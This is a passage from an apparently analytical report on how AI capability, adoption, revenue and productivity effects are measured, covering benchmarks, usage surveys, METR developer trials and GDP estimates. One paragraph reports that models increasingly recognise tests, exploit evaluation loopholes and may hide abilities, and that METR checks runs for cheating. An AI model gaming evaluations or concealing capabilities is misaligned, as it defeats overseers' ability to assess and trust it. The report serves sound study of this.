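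At a 15.8% success rate on the freelance projects, trying the AI first saves money only if the attempt and the check together cost less than 15.8% of the freelancer's fee. That is about $100 for the average project and about $32 for the median one. Fable 5 could spend up to $150 per attempt, so some attempts may already have cost less. If costs fell 13-fold, $150 would become about $12. Trying the AI first would then make sense on most projects, even with no improvement in the success rate, as long as checking was cheap.

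The trend applies to scores that models have already reached. The newest result usually costs more, as it did with Fable 5's tripled budget. A viewer who dismisses a demonstration because it was expensive could be out of date within a year, but assuming that next year's best system will be cheap to run could be just as wrong.

### What the tests leave out

Brand and Burnham note that GDPval and the Remote Labor Index each start from one fixed set of instructions, with nearly everything the worker needs attached. Real clients often don't know what they want until they see a draft. An agent that starts the wrong project when a request is vague would lose no points on either test, because neither includes vague requests.

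Test tasks also lack context. METR says its two-hour tasks are what a new employee or a freelancer could do in two hours, and that someone who already knew the project would be quicker. So a two-hour horizon covers work that would take an experienced colleague less than two hours. APEX-Agents, a benchmark of banking, consulting and legal tasks, addresses part of this by mixing the useful files with irrelevant ones. In February 2026 the best model scored 30% on it, even though its tasks take people only about two hours. APEX-Agents also uses tasks refined to be hard for models, so it isn't clear how much of the low score comes from the irrelevant files.

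Hong (2026) describes in *How good are Fable 5.2 and GPT-6.2 Astra at real work?* how Epoch AI tested six models on real tasks from its own work. None met the standard it expects of an employee, including the two that lead its index of AI capabilities. Epoch AI is one small organisation with its own idea of good work, but its staff knew exactly what they needed, which outside graders rarely do.

Mistakes on a benchmark have no real consequences. A model that scores 90% only loses marks for the other 10%, even if one of those errors is a made-up court case in a legal brief. Some newer tests are stricter. Artificial Analysis runs a legal benchmark, with tasks from the company Harvey, that gives no credit to work containing a serious fabrication, even if the work meets every requirement. That is closer to how a court would judge it, but no lawyer has to answer for the result. Trials in real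 workplaces better show how people act when they are accountable for the work.

A model may also have seen a public question and its answer during training, so the Remote Labor Index keeps 230 of its 240 projects private, and Kelly and colleagues hold back 432 of their 544 questions. GDPval has a related problem because over half of its tasks depend on looking things up online, and about 5% of its public tasks are set at a date that has since passed. One asks for an analysis of the energy market in the first half of 2025, which is easier for a model that can look up what happened.

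Bengio and colleagues report that it has become more common for models to tell tests from real use and to exploit loopholes in evaluations. A model that fools the scoring program looks more capable than it is, so METR's staff search runs for cheating, first automatically and then by hand, before they publish a horizon. A model that recognises a test could instead hide something it can do. Bengio and colleagues worry most about this second case, since a dangerous ability could then go unnoticed until after release.

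## Who uses AI, how often and at what price

A model that does well in tests has little effect on the economy until people use it, and published usage figures vary widely in how informative they are.

### From announcements to renewals

The usual measures of adoption and use run roughly in this order, starting with those that mislead most easily.

| Measure | What it leaves open |
|---|---|
| Announcements | Whether anyone will use the product |
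| Downloads and accounts | Whether people came back after signing up |
| "Ever used" | Whether they used it once or every day |
| Weekly and daily use | Whether they used it for a minute or an afternoon |
| Retention | How much the remaining users do with it |
| Hours | Whether the time was useful |
| Share of tasks | How much of each task the AI did |
| Payment | Whether the buyer's staff use it |
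| Renewal | Whether the price covers the seller's costs |

The measures are ordered by how much each requires of the user. Signing up takes a minute, whereas someone who renews a subscription is paying again for a product they already know. The order is rough because any of the measures can mislead. Hours of use can rise because a tool is slow, and a firm can buy licences that its staff never use, much as people bought 3D televisions and didn't watch 3D.

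Mark Zuckerberg, Meta's chief executive, said in October 2026 that more than 10 million people in the US and Canada had set up accounts for Muse, the company's AI agent, in a month and a half. The figure is good evidence of curiosity and of Meta's reach, but it doesn't show how many people opened Muse again in the second week, what they asked it to do or whether they would pay for it. Meta could have made the same announcement whether a tenth of the account holders became weekly users, about one million people, or four-fifths did, about eight million. Many people who bought Meta's earlier Quest headsets stopped using them.

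The share of workers who use AI depends heavily on how often they must use it to be counted. In February 2026 Gallup surveyed 23,717 American employees and found that half used AI in their work, 28% used it at least a few times a week and 13% used it daily, according to Tech Newsday's *AI use hits 50% of U.S. workforce* (2026). By August, 32% used it at least a few times a week and 16% used it daily, according to Gallup's *Artificial Intelligence* (2026). The technology analyst Benedict Evans argued in 2025 that daily use is the measure to follow, since most people who had tried AI chatbots used them only every week or two.

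Regular use can still be light. Yotzov, Barrero and colleagues (2026), in *Firm Data on AI*, surveyed nearly 6,000 senior executives in the US, Britain, Germany and Australia. More than two-thirds used AI regularly, but for an average of only 1.5 hours a week.

The best evidence on the share of work tasks that AI helps with comes from the household survey in Bick, Blandin and colleagues' *What Work Does Generative AI Do?* (2026), which questions about 5,000 Americans aged 18 to 64 in each round. The survey shows workers the ten most important tasks listed for their occupation in a US government database, then asks which ones they do and which ones AI helps with. By May 2026, 45% of workers used generative AI for their jobs, and 62% of adults in this age group used it at work or elsewhere. FRED's *Generative Artificial Intelligence, Adoption Rate Overall* (2026) shows this overall rate rising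 every quarter from 44.6% in the third quarter of 2024.

Bick and colleagues call this adoption "widespread but shallow". In four out of five occupations, more than 20% of workers use AI, but for any given task, at most 70% of the people who do it use AI. The most common use, reading documents to gather technical information, reaches 61%. Use ranges from 87% of computer and information research scientists to 5% of animal caretakers. People doing nearly the same work often differ in whether they use AI, so a list of tasks that AI can do is a poor guide to who uses it.

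The number of workers using AI has grown, but the average time they spend on it at work has been flat since late 2024. People may be trying AI, finding a few uses and stopping there. But Bick and colleagues also found that experienced users use AI for more tasks, so light use by newcomers may be offsetting heavier use by experienced users.

### Why published adoption rates differ

*Monitoring AI Adoption in the US Economy* (Allen, 2026), a Federal Reserve note, compares three surveys that gave adoption figures of 18%, 41% and 78% for late 2025. *AI adoption in 2026* (Benaich, 2026) adds two others, from the consultancy McKinsey and from Ramp, which processes businesses' spending. The table gives the latest available figure for each. The Census Bureau's figure comes from Kent Applied's *Healthcare's AI use, every two weeks*.

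| Source | Group | What counts as use | Share |
|---|---|---|---|
| Census Bureau | US businesses with employees | AI in any business function in the past two weeks | 25.0%, October 2026 |
| Bick and colleagues | US workers aged 18–64 | Generative AI for the job | 45%, May 2026 |
| Ramp | Businesses in Ramp's payment records | A payment for AI that month | 55.9%, September 2026 |
| Atlanta Fed | US firms, weighted by number of staff | An executive says the firm uses AI | 78%, November 2025 |
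| McKinsey | 1,719 people in 97 countries | Regular AI use in at least one business function | Nearly 90%, mid-2026 |

Allen reports that 95% of American firms have fewer than 50 employees but employ only 27% of workers, while the 0.9% with at least 250 employees employ 56%. Large firms are also more likely to use AI, so an estimate of AI use is lower when it weights every firm equally than when it weights every worker equally. Allen thinks differences of this kind are the main reason the surveys disagree.

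Weighting by employment probably explains only part of the gap between the Census Bureau's figure for AI use by firms, 18%, and the Atlanta Fed's, 78%. *The Microstructure of AI Diffusion* (2026), a Census Bureau working paper, weighted the Bureau's results by employment, and the share rose to 32%, which closes 14 points of the 60-point gap. The rest must come from other differences, such as who answers. The Atlanta Fed asks senior executives, and Allen suggests they may now feel pressure to say that their firms use AI. The Census Bureau's respondents may not know what their colleagues do, or may think a few chats with ChatGPT too trivial to report.

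The 32% is also lower than the 41% of workers who said they used generative AI for their jobs. Even if everyone at the firms reporting AI use had used it, they wouldn't account for the full 41%. The two surveys don't cover quite the same workforce, but it seems likely that many people use AI at firms that told the Census Bureau they don't.

Ramp's figure is more than double the Census Bureau's for a different reason, most likely that Ramp's customers are unusual. Its payment records leave out free tools and AI features inside other software, as the St. Louis Fed's *Which businesses are using AI technology?* (2026) points out, and this should make its figure lower. The St. Louis Fed's summary that "more than half of all businesses" pay for AI should therefore be read as more than half of Ramp's customers. McKinsey's respondents are unusual too, since 36% work for organisations with revenue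 above $1 billion.

The household survey can undercount the use of AI features bundled into ordinary software. Someone who accepts an automatic writing suggestion may not think of it as AI, so Bick and colleagues treat their figures as a lower bound.

### What a change of wording can do

The Census Bureau surveys 1.2 million businesses in rotating groups, with each business answering every 12 weeks. It first asked about AI in September 2023, when 3.7% of businesses said they had used it in the previous two weeks. By late 2025 the figure was about 10%, and then it jumped to about 18%, according to *AI and Employment* (Tabarrok, 2026). The jump came from a change in the question. *Large Firms With at Least 20 Employees Biggest AI Users* (U.S. Census Bureau, 2026) explains that the Bureau had been asking about AI used "in producing goods or services", wording meant to exclude simple jobs such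 as drafting emails. In November 2025 it began asking about "any business function". Allen found that the reported rate rose by 47% in professional services and by 159% in manufacturing, presumably because many manufacturers used AI in the office and not on the production line.

Many people wrongly took results from the old question as a sign that AI use was in decline. In September 2025 the investment firm Apollo published a chart of those results, in which AI use among companies with at least 250 employees had peaked at around 14% and slipped to 12%. Willison (2026), in *The U.S. Census Bureau and “Super Intelligence”*, updated the chart with the new question and got about 30% for those companies in February 2026 and 40.7% in October. The jump from 12% to 30% is mostly due to the change in wording, but the question stayed the same during the rise from 30% to 41%, which took about eight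 months.

Following a presidential order, the Bureau changed the wording again on 19 October 2026 and now asks whether a business used "Super Intelligence or SI (formerly referred to as Artificial Intelligence or AI)". The new name has had little visible effect on total use, which was 24.6% in the last survey with the old wording and 24.2% and 25.0% in the next two. IBTimes UK's *More US Businesses Say They 'Do Not Know' Whether They Use AI* (2026) reports that 13.9% of businesses now say they don't know, compared with the 10–11% Allen found at the end of 2025, though nobody has shown that the new name caused the increase.

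Businesses' forecasts of their own AI use have become more accurate. TechInformed describes a study by the US Bureau of Economic Analysis that compared how many businesses expected to use AI within six months with how many did. In the third quarter of 2023, businesses expected the share using AI to grow by more than 25%, but it grew by 14%. At the end of 2025, just over 20% expected to be using AI, and just over 21% were by the following spring. The later forecast was easier because most of the businesses that expected to use AI already did.

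### What chat logs add

OpenAI's *How People Use ChatGPT* (Chatterji, Cunningham and colleagues, 2025), a study of what people type, reports that 700 million people were sending about 18 billion messages a week in July 2025, or roughly 26 each. Messages unrelated to work had risen from 53% to more than 70% of the total over the previous year, so growth in ChatGPT's traffic is a poor measure of growth in its use at work.

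Anthropic's Economic Index similarly analyses conversations with Claude. For its January report, Anthropic (2026) had Claude answer set questions about anonymised transcripts, such as how hard each task was, how much freedom the user gave Claude, whether the purpose was work and whether Claude succeeded. A model may be lenient when judging its own success, as the graders of the freelance projects found. The March edition covers a single week in February 2026. The June edition separates conversations from use by other companies' software, and adds a survey of users because transcripts don't show what happens after a conversation ends.

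Logs record real behaviour, so they don't depend on what people remember or are willing to admit. But they leave out people who don't use AI, so nobody can calculate an adoption rate from them alone, and each company's logs cover only its own customers. Bick and colleagues compared their survey with logs from Anthropic, OpenAI and Microsoft and found that no two of the four sources agreed closely on which tasks people use AI for. Every correlation was below 0.4, where 1 would be perfect agreement.

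One problem is that the logs rarely show the user's job, so a lawyer polishing a contract and a scientist polishing a paper both look like someone editing a document. More than 15% of OpenAI's chats were classified under the task "Edit written materials or documents", although only 2.4% of workers have an occupation that includes it. Some researchers have used such logs to estimate which occupations AI affects most, but Bick and colleagues think those estimates are likely to be inaccurate. The logs seem more trustworthy on basic activities, since writing is the most common one both in OpenAI's data and in earlier rounds of the survey.

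### Capability and use in nine occupations

In *The Open Source Economic Index of AI Adoption and Capability*, Somerstep, Guha and colleagues (2026) tried to compare what AI can do with what people use it for. To measure use, they started with 3.2 million public conversations from WildChat, a project that gave people free access to ChatGPT. They removed duplicates and conversations not in English, used a model to pick out the 47% related to work, and matched those to tasks in the same government database that Bick and colleagues use.

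To test what AI can do, Somerstep and colleagues generated almost 5,000 workplace requests in nine occupations that appear often in the chats. In one, an agent has to find an employee, check her leave, write a quiz on the programming language Python and schedule the exam. The agent, built on the Chinese model Kimi K2.5, worked either alone or with a simulated user who answered its questions and steered it. They report that in all nine occupations, AI could do more than people were using it for.

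However, many of the chats in this comparison involved models as old as GPT-3.5, whereas Kimi K2.5 came out in 2026, so there would be a gap even if people had taken up every new ability at once. A request counted as "used" if its tasks appeared at least four times in the chats, and a different cut-off would have changed the size of the gap. The test also seems to overstate capability. A model invented the requests, simulated the tools and played the user, and another AI judged the results. The agent could get a perfect mark for following the right sequence of steps even if it made mistakes within them. Across all the requests, it made only about 60% of the required tool calls correctly.

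Steering from the simulated user helped the agent finish, but it made the agent's individual tool calls less accurate and its claims less well supported by the tool results. A real user who looked only at the finished exam schedule might not notice its wrong date.

The most useful result may be Somerstep and colleagues' finding that AI was used for at least three-quarters of tasks in only 0.4% of occupations. An earlier estimate from Anthropic's index was 4%. Both figures are small, which fits the household survey, but the chats are too old to show current use.

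### What a launch does to downloads

For *Three Strategic Bets on AI's Future*, researchers at the University of Maryland's Smith School used worldwide data from Apple's and Google's app stores on seven AI assistants from May 2023 to December 2025. Major product launches tended to coincide with growth in the whole category, and there was little sign that one assistant's launch took users from the others. A prominent launch seems to advertise AI in general as well as the company behind it.

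Timing alone doesn't establish cause, because a company may launch when interest is already rising, and several companies often launch within weeks of each other. The finding also has a simple explanation, since assistants are free to install and people can keep several on one phone. Someone who downloads Gemini after a launch but still uses ChatGPT every day adds to the category's downloads without adding much use. A rush of downloads can also fade quickly, as it did for OpenAI's Sora app.

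In Ramp's records of business payments, the share of businesses paying OpenAI levelled off late in 2025, while the share paying Anthropic grew faster in early 2026 and overtook it. Anthropic didn't necessarily take customers from OpenAI, since a business can pay both. But OpenAI's lead in chatbots, built on a famous launch, didn't guarantee it a lead among paying businesses.

### Revenue as an indicator

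Vinsel and Funk would ignore all of these counts and look at market size and profit. They argue that companies and individuals would buy a technology if they found it useful, so these measures show what publicity hides. They also judged start-ups by their profits. Citing the economist Jay Ritter, they report that about 20% of start-ups listing on the stock market in the early 1980s had lost money in the previous year, compared with more than 80% by the early 2020s. By their own count, over 90% of start-ups valued at $1 billion or more before listing had lost money over their whole existence. Uber alone had lost $29.5 billion, largely, they thought, because it used investors' money to keep fares artificially low.

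Paying for a product is stronger evidence that people value it than admiring it, as visitors did with AT&T's picture telephone, because buyers have to give up something else they could buy. But a subsidised price shows only that people like the product when somebody else pays part of the bill. AI companies have sometimes sold below cost. In January 2025 Sam Altman said that OpenAI was losing money on its $200-a-month subscription because people used it much more than the company had expected. Customers plainly valued the subscription, but the price was too low to show that OpenAI had a viable business.

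Revenue has grown enormously since Vinsel and Funk put the whole AI market at $17 billion. OpenAI's finance chief, Sarah Friar, said in January 2026 that the company's annualised revenue had passed $20 billion, up from $6 billion a year earlier. On their own test of market size, AI no longer looks like a technology that people decline to buy. (Annualised revenue usually means the latest month multiplied by 12, so it assumes that nobody cancels.)

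The number of paying customers matters too. A thousand firms that each pay $1 million are stronger evidence of demand than one firm that pays $1 billion, particularly if that firm is another AI company spending its investors' money. In January 2026 Microsoft said that OpenAI accounted for about 45% of the $625 billion of business that commercial customers had contracted for but not yet received. Revenue can also depend on a single kind of work. Allen notes that heavy use in a few areas, such as software engineering, might be enough to justify the spending on AI, though that would reveal little about demand in the rest of the economy.

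Renewal rates would help show whether subscribers stay, but AI companies rarely publish them. If 97% of subscribers renew each month, 69% are left after a year; at 90%, only 28% are. A company can report the same revenue growth in either case if it signs up enough new customers, until it runs out of people to sign up.

The standard reply to Vinsel and Funk is that technologies that later became profitable often lost money early. Amazon, founded in 1994, made its first annual profit in 2003. Uber is a more awkward case for them. In 2022 they expected it to become an expensive service for the well-off and thought bankruptcy was increasingly possible for companies like it, but Uber made an operating profit in 2023.

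But this reply, like the list of 19 failures, relies on cases chosen by their outcome. Many dot-com firms lost money and then closed, so early losses alone are weak evidence about a company's prospects. A better test is whether the company loses money on each customer or only on growth. An online shop that earns a margin on every order but spends more than that on new warehouses can become profitable by slowing its expansion. A company that charges $20 for a service that costs it $30 loses more with every customer it adds, unless its costs fall.

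If costs fell 13-fold a year, as Epoch AI estimated, that $30 service would cost about $2.30 a year later. But customers rarely stay with last year's model. If they switch to a new one, or to an agent that uses 13 times as much computing, the cost returns to $30. Whether AI companies can make money therefore depends partly on how many customers will accept last year's quality at a lower cost, and partly on what the rest would pay for the newest model. The number of customers who stayed after a price rise would be better evidence of what they will pay than a survey.

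## Measured effects on work and output

Customers who keep paying for an AI tool presumably believe it helps, but they may be wrong. Researchers can check with a randomised trial, in which the people who use the tool, or the jobs they use it for, are assigned at random.

### METR's developer trials

*Measuring the Impact of Early-2025 AI on Experienced Open-Source Developer Productivity* (Becker, Rush and colleagues, 2025) reports a trial by METR, the group that measures time horizons. The result surprised almost everyone involved. METR recruited 16 programmers who had spent an average of five years on large open-source projects, whose code anyone can read and improve. The programmers listed real jobs that needed doing, such as fixing a bug, and estimated how long each would take with and without AI. A computerized coin flip then decided whether they could use AI on that job.

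Listing the tasks in advance made the measurement harder to distort. Many earlier studies counted lines of code or completed tasks, and both can rise without anyone getting more done, because AI may write wordier code or people may split one task into three.

The 246 jobs took about two hours each on average. The developers expected AI to cut their time by 24%. After the trial they thought it had cut their time by 20%, but the jobs took 19% longer when AI was allowed. Economists and machine-learning experts were further off, having predicted cuts of 39% and 38%. The sample was small, and the plausible range for the slowdown ran from 2% to 39%.

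Developers accepted fewer than 44% of the AI's suggestions and spent 9% of their time checking and tidying its work. They slowed down most on the tasks they knew best. The projects averaged more than a million lines of code and relied on a lot of unwritten knowledge the AI lacked. Becker and colleagues warned against applying the result to new projects or unfamiliar code, where AI might help a great deal.

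The developers predicted fairly well which jobs would take longest, but they misjudged how the AI affected their speed. Some said that working with it took less effort, so they may have mistaken ease for speed, though the evidence for this is mixed.

METR began a second trial in August 2025 using newer tools, with ten of the original developers and 47 new ones. METR (2026) reported in February that AI had cut task time by 18% for the original developers (plausible range 38% less to 9% more) and by 4% for the new ones (15% less to 9% more). Both ranges include zero, so AI may have had no effect on either group's time.

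METR thinks the tools really had improved, but it calls its data very weak evidence of how much. By late 2025 many developers refused to take part because they didn't want to do half their work without AI. METR had also cut the pay from $150 an hour to $50. Between 30% and 50% of those who did take part held back some jobs. One avoided any job that would take two hours with AI but 20 by hand, in case it was randomly assigned to be done without AI.

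Suppose a developer has ten one-hour jobs, and AI saves 80% of the time on three of them and nothing on the other seven. The true average saving is 24%, but if the developer keeps those three jobs out of the trial, it finds no saving. METR's estimates are therefore probably too low. The first trial had some of the same problem, since the participant who wrote *I was one of the developers in the @METR_Evals study* also held back important or daunting tasks.

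Some developers in the second trial also ran several agents at once and couldn't say how long any one job had taken. METR is redesigning the experiment and using surveys in the meantime. Between February and April, METR (2026) asked 349 technical workers how much AI had changed their work. The median answers were that AI made them three times as fast but raised the value of their work only 1.4 to 2 times, depending on the wording of the question. People can use AI to quickly build things that weren't worth building before, such as an elaborate dashboard for a small project.

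Even the lower figures may be too high. Only about 2% of the people METR emailed replied. METR's own staff, who knew about the earlier trial, reported the smallest gains of any group. Seven respondents claimed at least a tenfold increase in value on two or more questions. METR could examine the public work of two of them and was confident that both had overstated the change.

### Who gains, and why expectations overshoot

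Brynjolfsson, Li and Raymond found that an AI assistant raised the productivity of 5,172 customer support agents by 15% on average, according to Lobentanzer (2026) in *Quantifying the Expectation-Realisation Gap for Agentic AI Systems*. Most of the gain went to newer and less skilled agents, while the most experienced gained little and sometimes did slightly worse work. The assistant also helped more with unusual problems than with familiar ones.

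This fits METR's first result better than a comparison of the two averages would suggest. An assistant helps most when it supplies knowledge the worker lacks, and METR had chosen developers who knew their projects extremely well. Neither average is a good guide to the effect at a firm whose staff have a different mix of experience.

Lobentanzer's review sets expectations beside results in software and medicine.

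| Setting | Expected, claimed or felt | Measured |
|---|---|---|
| Experienced developers on their own projects | 24% less time | 19% more time |
| Freelancers writing a simple web server | 35% more productive | 56% faster |
| Doctors' notes, with Microsoft's DAX | Five minutes saved per visit | No clear effect in a trial, and about 46 seconds in another study |
| Epic's hospital warning system for sepsis | Accuracy score of 0.76–0.83 | 0.63 |
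| IBM's Watson, advising on cancer treatment | Up to 96% agreement with specialists | 49% agreement |

(The accuracy score is the chance that the system rates a patient with sepsis as higher-risk than a patient without it, so 0.5 is no better than guessing.)

In the web-server case, by contrast, the freelancers underestimated how much AI had helped them. The two Watson figures are hard to compare because IBM's was for lung cancer and the 49% came from a Korean study of colon cancer. Watson and the sepsis system also weren't agents in the usual sense, since they gave advice or a warning rather than carrying out a task over many steps. The review therefore shows that sellers' figures often don't hold up when outsiders check them, but it provides much less evidence about agents.

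Lobentanzer offers three main explanations: people use the tools only some of the time, they have to check the output, and sellers and researchers measure different things. A trial with 238 doctors at the University of California, Los Angeles, illustrates partial use. It tested two programs that listen to a consultation and draft the notes. Nabla cut the time spent on notes by 9.5%, while DAX made no statistically clear difference. But doctors used the programs in only about a third of visits. If all of Nabla's saving came from those visits, it cut note-writing time in them by roughly 30%. A hospital that bought Nabla after seeing a demonstration would have judged its ability correctly but overestimated the total time it would save.

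Microsoft's five-minute figure for DAX and the 46-second saving found in one study probably differ partly because they measured different things. Doctors in that study had been spending 5.3 minutes per patient on records, so a five-minute saving would have eliminated nearly all of that work. Microsoft's figure may have covered other work as well. Doctors' impressions were also unreliable. In a study of 252 doctors, 86.5% thought they were spending less time on notes, but they were no more likely than the others to have saved time.

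The effect of experience on checking is less clear. Lobentanzer argues that experienced people check AI's work faster and are better at reorganising their own work around it. That may be true, but it seems at odds with the support study, in which the least experienced gained most. Perhaps expertise makes checking easier but also leaves less for the AI to add.

### The claim that 95% of AI pilots fail

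The most quoted figure on AI's returns comes from *The GenAI Divide*, a 2025 report by Project NANDA at the MIT Media Lab. It is usually quoted as showing that 95% of companies' generative AI pilots have no measurable effect on profit or loss. Investors took the figure as a judgment of AI as a whole and sold, but Fortune (2025) pointed out that this wasn't quite what the research had found. NANDA is also not neutral, since it designs technical standards for a future internet of AI agents.

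*The Deployment Wall* (Costa, 2026) reports that the project drew on about 150 interviews, 350 survey responses and 300 deployments. The 95% figure is hard to find in that material. *Why We Don't Believe MIT NANDA's Weird AI Study* (Futuriom, 2025) identifies the closest source as a chart of how many organisations took a task-specific AI tool from pilot to production. About 20% had run a pilot and 5% had reached production, so about a quarter of the organisations that ran a pilot succeeded, and the 95% includes organisations that never ran one. The 5% also excludes general chatbots, which the chart shows separately and which about 40% of organisations had put into use.

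"No measurable effect" is also a vague test. A tool that saves each employee 20 minutes a day won't change a company's accounts unless the company sells more or employs fewer people, and many companies never measure the time saved. Kevin Werbach, a professor at the Wharton business school, called on NANDA to release its full data or retract the report.

Other surveys suggest a high failure rate, though not 95%. S&P Global (2025) found that 42% of companies had abandoned most of their AI projects before production, up from 17% a year earlier. In the same survey, 46% said generative AI had not had a strong positive effect on any of their objectives, while 19% reported strong effects on most. These are companies' own judgements. A pilot is also meant to be a cheap way to find out what doesn't work, so some failures are healthy. It would help to know how often companies abandon pilots of ordinary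 software.

People still cite the 95% figure as fact. Costa, who works for the IT-services company HCLTech, bases a model on it in which projects pass through six stages and some drop out at each. If 60% survive each stage, for example, under 5% survive all six. But Costa's pass rates are illustrative, and anyone can get 5% by choosing suitable ones.

NANDA's evidence supports only the claim that in 2025 few companies had put a specialised generative AI tool into regular use and could point to a financial return. NANDA attributed this mainly to how companies adopted the tools, not to the quality of the models, so this finding is poor evidence that AI lacks capability.

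### What executives report

Yotzov and colleagues asked nearly 6,000 executives in four countries how AI had changed sales per employee at their firms over the previous three years, and 89% said it had made no difference. The average gain was 0.29%. This figure is rough because executives chose from five broad answers, and the researchers counted every small change as 2.5% and every large one as 7.5%. Since 69% of the firms used AI and only 11% reported any effect, at least five in six of the firms using AI reported none.

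Most of these firms had not been using AI for the full three years. Executives would also struggle to notice a small gain. If a tenth of a firm's staff save 5% of their time by using AI, the firm gains 0.5%, which normal changes in sales can easily hide.

The same executives expected AI to raise productivity by 1.4% over the next three years. Their past forecasts of their own sales and staffing a year ahead have been accurate, but AI's effects are harder to foresee. Some caution is sensible, because in McKinsey's *The state of AI in 2026* (2026), the share of people reporting that AI had reduced their organisation's workforce was about half the share who had expected this a year before.

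In *AI, productivity, and work*, Baslandze, Edwards and colleagues asked 734 American finance executives how much AI had raised productivity and, separately, how it had changed revenue and employment. The answers about revenue and employment implied a productivity gain of about 0.6% in 2025, less than the executives reported directly. Baslandze and colleagues think the difference reflects better quality and sales still to come. The executives may also have overestimated what AI had done, as METR's developers did.

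### Jobs

More than 90% of the executives in the four-country survey reported that AI had not affected employment so far. They expected it to cut jobs at their firms by 0.7% over three years, while American employees expected it to add 0.5%.

Yotzov and colleagues summarise several studies that found larger changes in particular groups. In American payroll data, employment of people aged 22 to 25 in the jobs most exposed to AI fell by 16% relative to other workers. Demand for freelance writing and translation fell by 20–50% after ChatGPT appeared, while demand for machine-learning programming rose by 24%. In Denmark, however, chatbots had almost no effect on pay or employment up to 2024.

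These findings can all be true. Young workers in exposed jobs are a small part of the workforce, and a 16% fall relative to others isn't a 16% fall in total jobs. Freelance work also changes faster than permanent employment, because a client can stop placing orders. Federal Reserve economists judged the effects on the American labour market to be small and somewhat mixed so far, but thought most of the change was still to come (Carollo, Crane and colleagues, 2026, *Artificial Intelligence and the U.S. Economy*).

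### Data centres and GDP

AI's largest visible effect on the economy so far comes from building data centres. In *The AI Boom's Two Engines*, Furman (2026) used the Federal Reserve's economic model to estimate the effect of this boom on the US economy. By the third quarter of 2026, spending on data centres and their equipment was 1.3% of GDP above its earlier trend, but GDP was only about 0.3% higher than it would have been without the boom.

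Imports account for nearly all of the difference. GDP measures what a country produces, so an imported chip is counted as investment and then subtracted as an import. Furman assumed that 75% of the extra spending went on imports, which leaves a quarter of 1.3%, or about 0.3%. Including the rise in share prices, which makes people richer and more willing to spend, brings the effect to about 0.6%. Furman stresses that this is only one model, and that it leaves out any productivity gains from using AI.

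Torsten Slok of the investment firm Apollo gave a much larger figure, estimating that AI-related investment contributed about 1.3 percentage points to recent US growth, according to EconoTimes' *Apollo Economist Says AI Investment Added 1.3 Percentage Points to U.S. Growth* (2026). The two figures aren't directly comparable, because Slok's is a contribution to growth and Furman's is a change in the level of GDP. But any estimate that counts the equipment without subtracting the imports will be far higher than Furman's.

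Neither number shows whether AI is useful. A data centre adds to GDP while people are building it, even if nobody uses it afterwards.

Productivity, or output per hour worked, is the better measure of usefulness, and in the US it has been growing faster than before. The Economic Innovation Group, a research organisation, considers a lasting rise in growth from 1.5% to 2.2% a year, which would leave output per hour about 7% higher after ten years than it would otherwise be. But the acceleration began when AI investment was still small, around the time the pandemic led more Americans to change jobs and start businesses. Carollo and colleagues also think it mostly predates generative AI. Both groups accept that AI may be contributing more now, and Furman sees signs of this that are "debatable and not large".

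Forecasts of the eventual effect differ enormously. Among those Yotzov and colleagues cite, Daron Acemoglu estimates that AI will raise US productivity by at most 0.66% over ten years in total, while Briggs and Kodnani estimate that generative AI could add 1.5 percentage points every year, or about 16% over ten years. (Acemoglu measures output against labour and capital together, and the others against labour alone, but this explains little of the gap.)

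### The productivity J-curve

In 1987 the economist Robert Solow wrote, "You can see the computer age everywhere but in the productivity statistics." Fortune (2026) drew the parallel with AI when the executive survey came out. One explanation for such delays is the productivity J-curve, which Erik Brynjolfsson, Daniel Rock and Chad Syverson described in 2021. To benefit from a general-purpose technology, firms have to train people and reorganise work. Statisticians count the cost of this but mostly don't count the result as output, so measured productivity stalls or falls at first and then jumps.

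Suppose a firm has 100 workers who each produce $100,000 a year. For two years it takes five of them off their normal work to redesign its operations around AI.

| Year | What happens | Measured output | Measured output per worker | Output including the redesign work |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | Before AI | $10.0m | $100,000 | $10.0m |
| 2 | Five workers redesign, 95 work as before | $9.5m | $95,000 | $10.0m |
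| 3 | Five redesign, and the other 95 are 4% more productive | $9.88m | $98,800 | $10.38m |
| 4 | All 100 work, 10% more productively than in year 1 | $11.0m | $110,000 | $11.0m |

The last column values the redesign at its cost of $500,000 a year. By the official measure, the firm's output falls in year 2, is still below its starting point in year 3, and rises 11% in year 4. When the redesign is counted as output, the firm's output never falls, and it rises 6% in year 4.

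A failed project looks the same at first. Even if the redesign is useless, measured output in year 2 is $9.5 million, and a manager can say that the gains are coming. People can therefore use the J-curve to excuse any lack of results, much as they can excuse a failed gadget by claiming it came too early.

The J-curve can explain only a limited gap between measured and true productivity. For measured productivity to stay flat while true productivity rises by 1% a year, unrecorded investment has to grow by about 1% of GDP every year. In the US, that is roughly $340 billion in the first year, $680 billion in the second and $1.7 trillion by the fifth. Investment on that scale should show up in other ways, such as in how staff spend their hours. Baslandze and colleagues found that firms spend little on AI per employee, and that most of it goes on subscriptions, services and training. The J-curve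 could be masking modest gains from AI in 2026, but probably not enormous ones.

### Will AI spread slowly or clear its own path?

Narayanan and Kapoor argue that institutions will slow the adoption of AI, as they did with electricity. Their opponents think capable AI can do much of the work of adoption itself.

The best evidence for the faster view comes from AI companies. Anthropic reported that its staff merged eight times as much code a day in the second quarter of 2026 as in 2021–2024. From this, Kwa (2026), a researcher at METR, calculated that coding agents alone had more than doubled the total output of Anthropic's researchers. If coding were only a third of their work, as Narayanan estimates for software engineers, even instant coding couldn't have doubled their output. Others at METR disagree with Kwa's conclusion, which assumes that each line of code is as good and as concise as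 before. That assumption is risky because, in METR's 2025 trial, developers wrote 47% more code for each hour they had expected a task to take when they could use AI, but took longer to finish.

To avoid measuring output in lines of code, Epoch AI had three AI models estimate how long each change to OpenAI's Codex software would have taken an engineer without AI. By these estimates, on a small but growing share of days, one person's contribution would have taken more than 24 hours of unaided work. The accuracy of the estimates depends on the models' judgement.

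*Artificial General Intelligence Forecasting and Scenario Analysis* (Sarma, Bhatt and colleagues, 2026) reports that the median expert in a 2023 survey expected machines to outperform people at every task by 2047, but expected full automation of labour only by 2116. This 69-year gap between capability and use is hard to take literally, since rewording a question can move such answers by 10 to 15 years, and the date for full automation was 48 years earlier than in the previous survey.

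The present evidence fits both views. Programmers went from being slower with AI to refusing to work without it in about a year, while American workers' average time with AI has been flat since late 2024. On the faster view, software is the first of many fields to change this quickly. Narayanan and Kapoor can reply that programming has few regulators and its results are easy to check. Researchers need data on which the two views' predictions differ.

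| Data | If institutions set the pace | If AI removes its own obstacles |
|---|---|---|
| Time a firm needs to connect AI to its systems | Stays roughly the same as models improve | Falls with each generation of models |
| Use in medicine and law compared with software | The gap lasts until rules and training change | The gap narrows as models improve |
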